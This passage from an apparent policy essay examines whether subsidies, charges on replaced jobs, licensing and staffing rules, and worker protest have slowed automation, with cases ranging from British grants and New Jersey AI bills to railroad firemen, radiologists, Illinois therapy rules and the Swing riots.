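The country may not gain the job either. Bartik counts a subsidy as a success when a firm chooses the place that offers it, but some of those firms would otherwise have created the same jobs in another state. A subsidy for keeping workers whom AI could replace would more often add to national employment, because the alternative to the job is often software.

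But such a subsidy might not save many jobs. The $5,000 credit in the original example was too small to save even one by itself.

### British grants to small and large firms

Some of the best evidence that subsidies can raise employment comes from Britain's Regional Selective Assistance programme, which gave investment grants to firms in struggling areas. Firms had to pay 65% of a project's cost themselves and show beforehand how it would create jobs, according to What Works Growth's *Area based initiatives*. They also had to sell mainly to national or international markets, so that they would be less likely to take customers from unsubsidised firms nearby.

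The effect of such a programme is hard to measure because the government aimed it at places and plants that were already doing badly, so a simple comparison makes the grants look useless or even harmful. Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Some causal effects of an industrial policy*, avoided this problem by using changes in the European rules that decided which areas could offer grants and how large the grants could be. These changes made some areas eligible for more money for reasons that had little to do with how their firms were doing at the time. Comparing areas by how the rules changed for them therefore separates the effect of the grants from the decline that led the government to offer them.

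Raising the maximum grant by ten percentage points of a project's cost increased manufacturing employment in an area by 10%, and unemployment fell. The whole effect came from small firms, while large companies took the subsidies without increasing their activity. An earlier version of the study, *The Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (2012), found no effect in firms with more than about 150 employees. It estimated that the programme cost $6,300 a job and found no sign that the jobs had moved from nearby areas.

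This is probably because small firms often cannot borrow enough for a profitable project, whereas a large company can usually finance one itself and treats the grant as extra profit. Large companies also have more sites to choose from, which helps them bargain for a subsidy they do not need.

Wink (2026), in *Economic development's broken math of buying jobs*, puts the cost of each job that American tax incentives create at about $436,000, nearly 70 times the British estimate. Some of that difference must come from the methods and years studied, so the ratio should not be taken literally, but the British rules were also stricter than those in many American deals.

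The British grants paid for investment, and employment rose with it, much as it did in the American factories that benefited from bonus depreciation. The subsidised firms became no more productive, which suggests they grew by doing more of the same work with more people. These results are encouraging for a small manufacturer that wants to expand, but they do not establish that a grant would persuade a firm to keep a person whose work a machine can already do.

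### Paying firms to keep staff through a slump

Short-time work schemes come closer to paying a firm to keep people it does not currently need. Under such a scheme, a factory with 100 workers but only enough work for 60 can put everyone on a three-day week instead of dismissing 40 people, and the government replaces part of the pay they lose. Germany and Italy used these schemes heavily in the recession that began in 2008.

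The economists Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied the Italian scheme by comparing firms just large enough to qualify with slightly smaller ones, both in industries the scheme covered and in industries it did not. Firms that used the scheme cut hours sharply and kept many more people on the payroll. But these firms tended to be less productive, and the jobs did not last much beyond the subsidy. In areas where many firms used the scheme, other employers grew more slowly because workers who might have joined them stayed in their existing jobs.

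So the scheme worked well when a firm's orders fell temporarily and badly when the firm's problem was permanent. The problem AI creates for workers is usually permanent, because people will not get the work back when the economy recovers. A similar subsidy for workers whom AI could replace would probably delay their dismissal and do little more. Beraja and Zorzi, who want automation to proceed more slowly while workers retrain, might still value the delay. The delay would help most if workers spent their free days preparing for a different job, but a scheme that pays them only while they stay with their employer is poorly suited to helping them leave.

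### Michigan's missing jobs

The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan that has long criticized business subsidies, examined eight large deals made under Governor Gretchen Whitmer. According to its *New Report* (2026), the projects had promised 20,595 jobs and had produced 602, about 3%, by June 2026. The state had committed $2.7 billion to them and paid out $1.8 billion. Companies cancelled two projects, and two others left little more than vacant sites. Two supported existing car plants. The remaining two are battery plants that are still under construction, and their owners have reduced their job targets.

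Quentin Messer, who runs the state's development agency, replied that it was too early to judge. He compared the critics to a new employee on a $100,000 salary who quits because the first pay cheque is for only a few thousand. He also said the agency's incentives depend on performance. He cited a study by the Upjohn Institute, where Bartik works, that estimated a battery plant in Lansing would bring residents $2.53 in benefits for every dollar of state support.

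James Hohman, who wrote the Mackinac Center's report, answered him in *How does MEDC chief's defense of business subsidies hold up?* (2026). He points out that the Upjohn estimate assumes the plant will create the jobs its owners promised. Four of the eight deals are no longer active, and the other four would create only 4,900 jobs even if they met all their current targets.

As Messer says, 602 is probably not the final number, because the battery plants are unfinished. But 4,900 would still be less than a quarter of the original promise. Of 42 Michigan deals announced between 2000 and 2020, only four produced more jobs than planned, and the 42 together delivered 9% of the jobs announced.

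Automation doesn't explain most of this shortfall, because the companies never built many of the workplaces. The case is more useful as evidence of how job targets are enforced. General Motors and LG received the full $600 million in direct payments the state had authorised for their plant, and had created 408 jobs. If they fail to reach 3,200, the state can't ask for its money back until 2030. Another $1.1 billion across the eight deals was for preparing sites and did not depend on what the companies did. An employer in that position could automate a good deal before repayment became an immediate concern.

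### Contracts for firms that need fewer people

A successful firm can still miss a headcount target if it automates. Eddow (2025) argues in *In Focus*, an article for the trade magazine *Area Development*, that such targets penalize companies as they evolve, and that payroll targets reward a different kind of growth. Some contracts instead set targets for how much the company invests.

The target a subsidy sets matters a lot to a firm considering automation. Suppose a factory promises 100 jobs at an average of $60,000. It then spends an extra $10 million on automation, cuts 40 jobs and hires better-paid technicians, leaving 60 people who earn an average of $100,000.

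| Target | Promise | After automation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 100 jobs | 60 jobs | The firm misses the target and may have to repay money |
| Payroll | $6 million a year | $6 million a year | The firm meets the target |
| Investment | $50 million | $60 million | The firm exceeds the target |

A subsidy with a headcount target discourages a factory from automating. A payroll target lets it replace some workers as long as it pays the others more, and an investment target encourages it to buy the machines. A payroll target can also weaken over time if the contract doesn't adjust it for inflation. If pay rises by 3% a year, a $6 million target that requires about 100 workers at first will require only about 75 after ten years.

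A state that switches a subsidy's target from the number of jobs to total payroll gives up much of its influence over whether employers replace workers. It still has sensible reasons to switch. Sixty well-paid employees may pay as much income tax as 100 on lower wages, and a factory that never automates might lose its customers and close.

Data centre tax breaks often require very few jobs. In February 2024, the development agency in Rockland County, New York, held a public hearing on a tax break for a JPMorganChase data centre, and nobody attended. The agency approved about $77 million in sales-tax exemptions for an expansion that would add one permanent job, Wink reports. The whole site employs 25 people.

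New Jersey's 2024 AI tax credit required new jobs, but its formula could cost the state $1 million or more for each one. The credit was the smallest of three amounts: 0.1% of the company's investment multiplied by the number of new full-time jobs, 25% of the investment, or $250 million, according to Deloitte's *New Jersey enacts tax credits related to investments in artificial intelligence*. A company that invested $1 billion would gain $1 million for each new job up to 250 jobs, and nothing for any beyond that. Investing more could reduce the number of jobs needed for the maximum credit. At $2 billion, each job would be worth $2 million, so 125 jobs would be enough.

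The state had set aside up to $500 million for this programme. In 2026, as data centres became unpopular with voters, it cancelled the $250 million it had not yet committed (Devine, 2026, *New Jersey gave data centers $500 million, then pretended to protect residents*).

### New Jersey's reward for keeping workers

New Jersey legislators now propose to pay companies that keep their workers while introducing AI. Assemblyman William Moen introduced the *New Jersey Artificial Intelligence Workforce Transition Act* (2026) in June, and state senator Andrew Zwicker was promoting a companion bill in September, as Bergeron reported in *Zwicker pitches AI jobs bill* (2026). Moen's bill would reward firms for using AI to assist workers instead of replacing them, and it rejects slowing innovation as a goal.

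A company that uses AI would receive a tax credit if it keeps its workforce at or above a baseline, which is the number of employees on the day the law takes effect. The credit would be $3,000 for each full-time-equivalent employee "retained above the baseline headcount", up to $750,000 a year. The credit would last five tax years.

The wording leaves some doubt about who earns the credit. Read literally, it pays only for employees above the baseline, so a company that keeps exactly the same number of people gets nothing. The explanatory statement attached to the bill, however, describes a reward for employers who "maintain worker headcount", which suggests that every retained employee should count. The two readings give very different results:

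| | Firm of 100 | Firm of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for keeping headcount unchanged, literal reading | $0 | $0 |
| Credit after growing by 10%, literal reading | $30,000 | $750,000 |
| Credit for keeping headcount unchanged, generous reading | $300,000 | $750,000 |
| Value per job, generous reading | $3,000 | $150 |

Under the generous reading, the cap takes effect at 250 employees. Above that size, the value per job falls as the firm grows, reaching $150 at 5,000 employees. That is less than 2% of the $9,590 the firm in the earlier example saves by replacing one employee.

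These averages understate the effect on small cuts. A firm that drops below the baseline by even one employee loses the whole credit. The firm of 100 would forfeit $300,000, so it would have to replace 32 people, nearly a third of its staff, before the savings exceeded the loss. The firm of 5,000 would have to replace 79, or 1.6%. The credit could therefore discourage a large company from cutting a few jobs but not from cutting 500. If AI cost $5,000 a year instead of $55,000, the savings would exceed the lost credit after six replacements at the small firm and 13 at the large one.

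This protection would be expensive. If AI threatened ten jobs in the firm of 100, New Jersey would pay $300,000 a year to prevent the firm from saving $95,900. The cap at least limits state spending on large companies, which the British evidence suggests are the least likely to change their plans for a subsidy.

Three other details would weaken the credit. The baseline counts each part-time employee as one person, but the later test counts full-time equivalents. A shop with 80 full-time and 40 half-time employees would have a baseline of 120 but only 100 full-time equivalents, so it would have to add the equivalent of 20 full-time jobs to qualify. The credit also doesn't depend on which jobs survive, so a company could replace ten bookkeepers with AI, hire ten salespeople and still claim it. Finally, a company could collect the credit for five years and then dismiss people without having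 to repay any of it.

A separate credit in the bill may help the bookkeepers more. It would cover all the direct costs of retraining an employee for a new role in the same company, up to $1 million a year.

### Charging for the jobs that go

Other legislators have proposed charging firms for replacing workers. In Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025), Niloy Ray, a lawyer who advises employers on AI, expects incentives to work better than penalties. But for a firm deciding whether to replace a particular employee, losing a $5,000 credit and paying a $5,000 charge have the same effect. The larger differences are that the government also pays credits for jobs that were never at risk, and that a charge requires someone to show that AI was the reason a job disappeared.

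The most detailed charge was in the *Mississippi Human Capital Supplemental Tax Act* (2026), which would have applied to employers with at least 50 people. An employer would have paid $5,000 a year for each of the first ten jobs lost to AI, $7,500 for each of the next 40 and $10,000 for each job beyond that. The rates would have been lower in the first two years. At the full rates, replacing 60 people would have cost $450,000 a year.

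If a firm saved $9,590 on each job, it would still replace 50 people. Replacing a 51st would cost $410 a year more than it saved, so the firm would stop at 50, at least until the price of the AI system fell by 1%.

New York's *robot tax act* (2025) would charge less. A company that replaced an employee with technology would make a one-time payment equal to the state and local taxes based on that employee's wages in their final year of work. If the payment were $3,000, the company in the example would recover it in about four months.

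Under another New York bill, the *New York workforce stabilization act* (2025), a company would pay an extra 2% of its business income once it had displaced a set number of people, which is 250 for companies with more than 1,000 employees. A company that size with $50 million of income could replace 249 people without owing the surcharge, but would owe $1 million if it replaced one more. It would have to replace at least another 105 before the extra savings covered the surcharge within a year. A company near the threshold would do best either to stop just below it or to go well past it. A company with no business income would owe nothing, however many people it replaced.

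The Mississippi bill failed in February 2026. The robot tax act was still in committee as of January, the date of the latest action listed in LegiList's *A 3719*. Neither gained much support, according to MultiState's August overview, *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*.

Proving why a job was lost would be difficult under any of these bills. The Mississippi bill came closest to a workable method. Employers would have compared their staffing in each job category with the year before they introduced AI, and a chief executive or finance officer would have had to certify the figures under penalty of perjury. The bill also covered jobs that a firm left unfilled because of AI, so it would have captured some replacement that layoff disclosure laws miss. The rate for these jobs would have been halved for the first two years if the previous employee had retired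 or resigned.

But a firm could still attribute the lost jobs to weak sales or outsourcing, and an auditor would struggle to prove otherwise. The charge also wouldn't apply to jobs that had never existed. An accounting firm that used AI to double its business without hiring anyone wouldn't pay it, and neither would a new competitor that had used AI from the start.

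## Whether licensing and staffing rules keep a human in the job

Licensing and staffing rules are easier to enforce than a charge on replaced jobs, because nobody has to prove why a job disappeared. Under a licensing rule, a machine may still help the licence holder with the reserved task. A staffing rule can keep a person in a job with little to do, like the safety monitors in some robotaxis.

Payment and liability rules can also keep a human in the job, even if they don't mention staff. Suppose an insurer pays a hospital $20 when a doctor reads a scan and nothing when software reads it. The doctor's time costs $15 and the software costs $1. The hospital earns $5 a scan by using the doctor and loses $1 by using only the software. A hospital also has reason to keep the doctor if its malpractice policy covers a doctor's mistakes but not those of software working alone.

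### Petrol pumps in New Jersey and Oregon

New Jersey banned drivers from filling their own tanks in 1949, and Oregon followed two years later. Both states cited the risk of fire. The bans protected attendants from a simple kind of labour substitution, in which customers work the pump themselves.

A ban like this can cost each driver so little that few would lobby a legislature against it. If an attendant costs a station $20 an hour and fills 20 cars an hour with ten gallons each, the service adds $1 a visit, or ten cents a gallon.

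Oregon ended its ban on self-service gas in stages. In 2015, legislators let stations in counties with fewer than 40,000 people offer self-service at night, and two years later they dropped the time limit for small eastern counties, according to Missoula Current's *Self-serve gas comes to Oregon's big cities*. The state fire marshal also suspended the ban during emergencies in 2020, 2021 and 2022, as the repeal's co-sponsor recalls in *Rep. Boshart Davis*. These suspensions served as statewide trials and probably made it harder to argue that drivers could not pump gas safely. Governor Tina Kotek signed the repeal on 4 August 2023, 72 years after the ban began. That left New Jersey as the only state with such a ban, Fortune (2023) reported.

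The new law still protects some attendants. Outside rural counties, a station can make no more than half of its pumps self-service, and someone must be available to serve drivers who want service, according to the Oregon Legislature's summary of the bill. The station must also charge the same price at every pump, so it cannot use a discount to move customers to self-service, and drivers who fill their own tanks help pay for the attendants.

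Public opinion seems to explain the two states' different paths better than safety does, since drivers almost everywhere else had been filling their own tanks for decades. Boshart Davis says polls consistently found that more than two-thirds of Oregonians wanted a choice. Of the roughly 5,000 people who wrote to Kotek about the bill, only a "narrow majority" supported it, according to The Chronicle's *Self-serve gasoline is now legal across Oregon*. In New Jersey, a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll found that 73% of residents preferred to have someone else pump their petrol.

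### Firemen on diesel trains

Firemen tended the fires on steam locomotives. Diesel locomotives have no fire, but in 1937 most American railroads agreed to carry firemen on nearly all of them. The concession looked small because the railroads had only 218 diesel locomotives and 43,624 steam ones, according to Emergency Board No. 208 (1985), a panel that President Reagan appointed to examine the dispute. *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads* cites an estimate from the time that the agreement would add about $445,000 a year to the railroads' payrolls. By 1963, when diesels had replaced steam, about 30,000 jobs were at stake.

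The railroads first made a concerted effort to end the requirement to employ firemen in 1956. A presidential commission then studied the industry's work rules for more than 13 months and reported in 1962 that thousands of firemen were not essential to safety or efficiency. The union did not accept this finding. In 1963, with a national strike approaching, Congress sent the dispute to binding arbitration.

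The arbitrators let the railroads eliminate most firemen's jobs on freight trains and in rail yards, but the union could keep 10% of those jobs in each district. Firemen with two years of service or less received severance pay and left at once. The railroads could move those with two to ten years of service to comparable jobs, with their earnings guaranteed for five years.

In 1959 the Southern Railway noticed that its contract did not explicitly require it to replace firemen who died, retired or quit, so it stopped hiring them. According to Time's *That's Railroadin'*, a federal court ordered the company more than three years later to put a fireman on every diesel until an adjustment board had settled the matter. The court treated the rule as a requirement for each locomotive. If the rule had protected only the firemen already employed, the Southern could have eliminated the job without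 dismissing anyone, as firms may now be doing with junior office staff.

State laws added another obstacle. A 1907 Arkansas law required a crew of six, including a fireman, on freight trains of more than 25 cars. Railroads called this featherbedding, or making employers pay for workers they don't need. Arkansas voters decisively rejected repeal in 1958, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in 1968. The court found the safety evidence conflicting. Accidents had risen between 1964 and 1966 as crews shrank, but the statistics did not show that smaller crews were the cause. The court concluded that legislators, not judges, should decide how much safety was worth paying for.

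The Arkansas law also exempted all 17 railroads that operated only within the state. The court accepted that short lines might be safer because their trains were slower, but the exemption put most of the cost of the extra workers on out-of-state companies.

In 1985 President Reagan's board found, as earlier panels had, that trains did not need firemen. This was 48 years after the first agreement and 26 years after the railroads finished replacing steam. The union replied that engineers came from the ranks of firemen, so the job was still needed for training, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. Employers who use AI for entry-level work may face the same problem, since they will still need experienced people later. But a railroad could train engineers without putting an apprentice on every train.

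The staffing rule delayed the replacement of firemen by decades. Their contracts and their ability to stop the trains kept them in the job long after official inquiries had rejected the argument that safety required them. They were still resisting in the summer of 1985, when their committees voted 46 to 43 against a national agreement that would have sent the future of the job to arbitration.

### The two-person crew rule

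Train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The two are usually an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the train and deals with problems. The federal safety regulator has spent much of the past decade deciding whether railroads may remove the conductor.

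The Federal Railroad Administration took up the question of minimum crew sizes after an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, killing 47 people. The agency proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, then withdrew the proposal in 2019 and tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. A federal court overturned the withdrawal in 2021. *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) made two people the default, and the rule took effect that June.

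Six railroads and two trade groups challenged the 2024 rule, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one on 11 August 2026. The Biden administration wrote the rule, but the Trump administration defended it in court, and the engineers' union, BLET, gave the Trump administration "full credit" for doing so. But in May the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) proposed to rescind another 2024 rule, on the certification of employees who work on railway signals.

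The crew rule allows exceptions. A smaller railroad can start running one-person trains that carry no dangerous cargo if it notifies the agency and meets safety conditions, including a device that stops the train when the engineer no longer responds. The largest railroads need approval and must show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. The agency publishes each application for comment and normally decides within 120 days. By April 2026, First Coast Railroad had asked to run one-person trains, according to PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026). The railroads told the court that the standard was virtually impossible to meet. The judges found no evidence of that, but only several years of agency decisions can show whether it is true.

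The rule may have saved few jobs so far. Vantuono's *FRA Crew Size Rule* reports that none of the largest railroads used one-person crews when the rule came out, because their union agreements did not permit them. The rule would matter more if a union agreed to give up the second crew member in return for higher pay. The agency estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, enough to pay only about ten employees like the one in the earlier example. The railroads argued that the largest cost was the wages they could have saved. The court called this speculative because the railroads can still apply to use one-person crews.

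The agency lacked the data to put a dollar value on the rule's benefits, and in 2019 it had said that accident records did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* also criticizes the lack of evidence. The agency found that the rate of accidents caused by human error rose 41% between 2013 and 2022, but most of the trains involved probably already had two people on board.

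The evidence for a second crew member comes mainly from research on how crews work and from individual incidents. A former engineer described a conductor who ran onto the nose of the locomotive to warn a child who had not reacted to the horn. A conductor can also set hand brakes or help clear a crossing for an ambulance. Major accidents are so rare that a regulator who waited for conclusive statistics might have to wait for several disasters. This is a good reason to make railroads test one-person crews before adopting them, but not to require two people regardless of the results.

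Some opponents of the rule meant to keep two people on a train warned that its costs would push freight onto the roads, where accidents may be more likely. The Federal Railroad Administration does not expect this. The risk would grow if trucks no longer needed drivers, because the rule could then move freight from trains with crews to driverless trucks.

### Why hospitals still employ radiologists

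Several rules keep radiologists in work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, has cleared most imaging software to assist a doctor, for example by marking a suspicious area or moving an urgent scan up the queue. Federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays one fee for taking a scan and another for a physician's interpretation. Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that some malpractice policies cover a diagnosis only if a physician has reviewed it.

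Demand for radiologists has been strong. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, according to Mousa. About 37,500 radiologists were treating Medicare patients in 2023. The Neiman Institute, a research group founded by the American College of Radiology, expects the number to reach about 47,000 by 2055 even if training places stop increasing.

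The rules are only part of the explanation. Hospitals order more scans every year and have struggled to fill vacancies, so software that speeds up the work has helped them with a backlog. Mousa also cites a study in which radiologists spent just 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors. Radiology therefore provides little evidence of what the rules would do if software could handle most of the job and there were too many radiologists.

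These rules can also change without a vote in Congress. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, and Medicare later set a payment for it. The same two decisions for chest X-rays would remove much of the protection described above.

Hospitals may need fewer doctors even if every scan still needs one. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial of about 80,000 women, whose first results appeared in 2023, AI scored the images and most of those it rated as lower risk went to a single radiologist. The reading workload fell by 44%, and radiologists detected slightly more cancers in the AI-supported group. A radiologist still read every image, so a law requiring one would not have prevented this reduction in workload.

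American hospitals usually have one reader for each mammogram, so their savings would have to come from faster reading. If a scan takes ten minutes to read but only two to check after AI has drafted the report, one radiologist can sign for as many scans as five used to read. This calculation doesn't account for how many mistakes a person catches at that speed. A licensing rule that sets no minimum reading time or maximum caseload does much more to keep a radiologist signing each report than to preserve the number of jobs.

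### Therapy in Illinois, prescriptions in Utah

Illinois reserved therapy for licensed professionals before AI had taken over much of the work. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. A therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but needs the client's written consent before using it on a recorded or transcribed session. AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. It may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

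The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. It also lets people discuss their depression with a general-purpose chatbot. So the law prevents a clinic from replacing its therapists with AI, but a therapist could still lose half of her clients to chatbots.

The safety case for requiring a human is stronger in therapy than at the petrol pump. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal person's despair can do terrible harm, and a licensing board cannot discipline it. But many people cannot find or afford a therapist, and for them the alternative may be no treatment. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth researchers, participants with depression reported an average fall of 51% in their symptoms. This suggests that the law may block something useful, but it does not establish that a chatbot is as good as a therapist,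 because researchers monitored the conversations and the comparison group was only on a waiting list.

Utah, by contrast, lets its office for AI policy suspend particular rules for a company while the company tests a product. Under one agreement, announced in January 2026, AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, and doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

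A second pilot began on 5 October and lets AI from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), describes how the oversight loosens:

| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
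| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The physician stops controlling individual prescriptions after the hundredth patient. After the five hundredth, the physician's workload depends on the size of the sample. If the sample stays fixed while the number of patients grows, the physician's share of the work falls towards zero.

Five hundred patients is enough to find common mistakes but not rare ones. Even if none of them came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. That is probably acceptable for acne cream, which rarely causes serious harm, but the test would be much too weak for a drug such as a blood thinner. A good record with acne cream could still be used to argue for the next exemption, which would put doctors' jobs, and perhaps patients, at risk.

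### What the rules on legal practice cover

American states let only licensed lawyers represent other people in court or advise them on their legal situation. A company that sold an AI system as a substitute for a lawyer could be guilty of unauthorised practice. A lawyer can use the same system but remains responsible for the result. The American Bar Association advised lawyers in 2024 to understand the AI tools they use and to check the output as closely as the task requires.

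People may still represent themselves with a chatbot's help. A corporation generally needs a lawyer to appear for it in court, but its own staff can review contracts with AI. A partner can also satisfy the rules by signing a brief written by AI rather than by an associate. The rules therefore protect court work better than the drafting and research that take up much of a junior lawyer's day.

Software sellers have fought over this boundary before. In January 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled that selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and contracts, amounted to practising law without a licence. But the public saw little harm in cheap wills, and within months the Texas legislature had exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court had thrown out the ruling.

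The case for the rules is that clients often cannot recognise bad advice until it is too late, and that a lawyer who gives it can lose their licence. Licensed lawyers can still be careless. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The rules also benefit lawyers commercially, and lawyers have a large part in writing them, as judges and through bar associations.

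### New York's protection for public employees

New York law directly protects public employees' jobs from AI, whether or not those jobs require a licence. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) bars public employers from using AI in ways that discharge or displace employees or cut their wages, benefits or non-overtime hours. It also bars the transfer of "existing duties and functions" from employees to an AI system. These limits have applied to state agencies since July 2025 and now also cover counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts and public universities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the latest version on 13 February 2026, after the Senate passed it 55 to 1, according to PRIA's *New York S 8831*.

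The ban on transferring duties goes further than the ban on dismissals. If a county clerk spends half the day entering forms, the county cannot give that work to AI even if it keeps the clerk at full pay. This prevents an employer from shifting a worker's tasks to AI and then leaving the job vacant when the worker retires. It also prevents the clerk from handing off tedious work to do something more useful.

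Supporters presented the law as a safeguard for the public. NYSUT (2025), the state's largest teachers' union, argued that AI should not be the sole decision-maker for services on which millions of New Yorkers depend. The current law is harder to defend on those grounds. The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* traces it through four versions and finds that legislators twice enacted requirements for human review and impact assessments, then repealed them before they took effect. They kept and expanded the job protections. The institute, a conservative think tank, opposes the law, but the sequence of enactments supports its charge that the law now does more for public employees than for the people they serve.

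The protection has gaps. The original bill also barred agencies from giving AI "future duties" that employees would ordinarily perform, but legislators removed this provision early in 2025. A new benefits programme could probably use AI from the start, without ever hiring people to process claims. The law's definition of AI also excludes basic automation and systems that don't directly affect the public. An agency could lawfully replace a clerk with an older rule-based program but not with a better AI system, which would redirect automation towards older technology.

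The Manhattan Institute found no reported disputes under the law, so nobody yet knows how strictly it will apply. A case from Nassau County suggests what a dispute might look like. In September 2025, before the law covered counties, a union complained that the district attorney's office had automated the entry of case information and reduced union members' overtime. The law's protection of hours would not help them because it excludes overtime, but the ban on transferring duties might.

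Because this law covers only public employers, the pressure to weaken it will come from budgets and from residents who want faster service, rather than from competition. The protections expire on 1 July 2028 unless legislators renew them.

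## Whether protest, strikes and union contracts hold back machines

New York's public employees depend on legislators to renew their protection. Other workers have resisted machines more directly, by breaking them, going on strike or bargaining over how employers may use them. English textile workers and farm labourers both broke machines in the early nineteenth century, but the farm labourers were more successful at delaying the machines' use.

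### The Luddites

The Luddites began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in March 1811. Many of the machines were stocking frames, which English knitters had used for about two centuries. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, the knitters complained that hosiers, who supplied the work and sold the stockings, had cut pay, hired people without apprenticeships, paid in goods instead of cash and used wide frames to make cheap, inferior stockings. When a group broke into a hosier's house at Bulwell that November, they smashed the wide frames and left the standard ones alone. A magistrate's letter from February 1812, reproduced in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, gives low pay as the main grievance.

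The replacement of workers by machines mattered more in the north. Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears, attacked frames that did the same job. Lancashire Luddites attacked power looms, though the movement there overlapped with food riots and radical politics.

Luddites had broken more than 800 frames by 1812, according to Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking*. The Victorian Web puts the total at about 1,000 machines between March 1811 and February 1812, at a cost of £6,000 to £10,000. The government sent about 12,000 troops and raised the maximum penalty for frame breaking from 14 years' transportation to death. The main wave was over by December 1812, which EBSCO attributes partly to this suppression and partly to better economic conditions. The authorities executed 17 men the following year.

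The Luddites won better pay for some knitters, and around Leeds most of the shearing frames outside the largest mills were out of use within a fortnight, because Luddites had broken them or the owners had disabled them. But the largest mills could defend themselves. At Rawfolds in April 1812, an armed guard fought off the attackers and killed two of them. The campaign probably helped the large mills, since they kept their machines while small workshops had to give theirs up.

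Employers could also move. After Luddites attacked John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough in June 1816, he took his business to Tiverton in Devon. Even where workers kept machines out, they could lose their jobs to places that used them. The woollen districts of Essex and East Anglia had almost no work left by 1816, which Griffin attributes to competition from Yorkshire, where more machinery was in use.

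### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers threshed grain by hand, using a flail to separate it from its husks, and this work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began to destroy the machines, and the unrest spread to 45 counties. It became known as the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", a name that appeared on threatening letters. People attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

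Bad harvests, low wages and stingy poor relief also angered labourers, so it isn't obvious how much of the unrest the machines caused. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested this with data on 9,674 parishes. They located machines using agricultural surveys of the time and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, such as those for farms with a threshing machine. They took the riots from court records and newspaper reports. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with one.

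This comparison could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soil. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and heavy clay soil in Britain was poor for wheat. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none. Unrest was similar in both kinds of parish before the machines spread, so a difference in 1830 probably came from the machines.

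By this method, each extra machine caused 6.4 to 6.6 more incidents between 1830 and 1832, against fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger estimate is hard to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 incidents. Much of the difference probably comes from machines missing from the data. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had advertised one. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect is closer to 0.7 incidents per machine, which is still substantial.

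Labourers with other options for work rioted less. In parishes close to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in more distant parishes. Caprettini and Voth treat this result as suggestive because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups.

### How long the riots delayed the machine

Collins reports in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880* that many farmers put their threshing machines away after the riots, sometimes on their landlords' orders. Griffin finds that in many districts the machines did not come back into general use until the start of the 1840s, about ten years later.

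An earlier version of the riot study, Voth and Caprettini's *Rage Against the Machines* (2017, revised 2019), also covers the years after the riots. Among rural parishes within 35 kilometres of an attack on a threshing machine, those at an average distance from a riot adopted 42% more threshing and mowing machines between 1832 and 1853 than those where riots occurred. This result is not in the main text of the published article. It also relies on newspaper advertisements, which may miss machines where riots occurred because farmers who feared arson had good reason not to advertise them.

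Threshing machines came back into use. Collins links their faster spread after 1835 to growing demand for farm labour and, from 1850, to labourers leaving the countryside. At first, some farmers threshed only their wheat by machine and kept using the flail for barley, to avoid displacing too many people at once. By about 1880, machines threshed almost all British corn.

### Why the farm labourers did better

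The state was at least as harsh with the farm labourers. Courts sentenced 505 people to transportation and 644 to prison for the Swing riots, and 19 people were hanged. The labourers could not vote, so they lacked political power in the usual sense. Frey's theory that machines spread when the losers cannot block them fits this case only if blocking includes arson. Such attacks were hard to prevent because soldiers could guard a large mill but not every farm in southern England.

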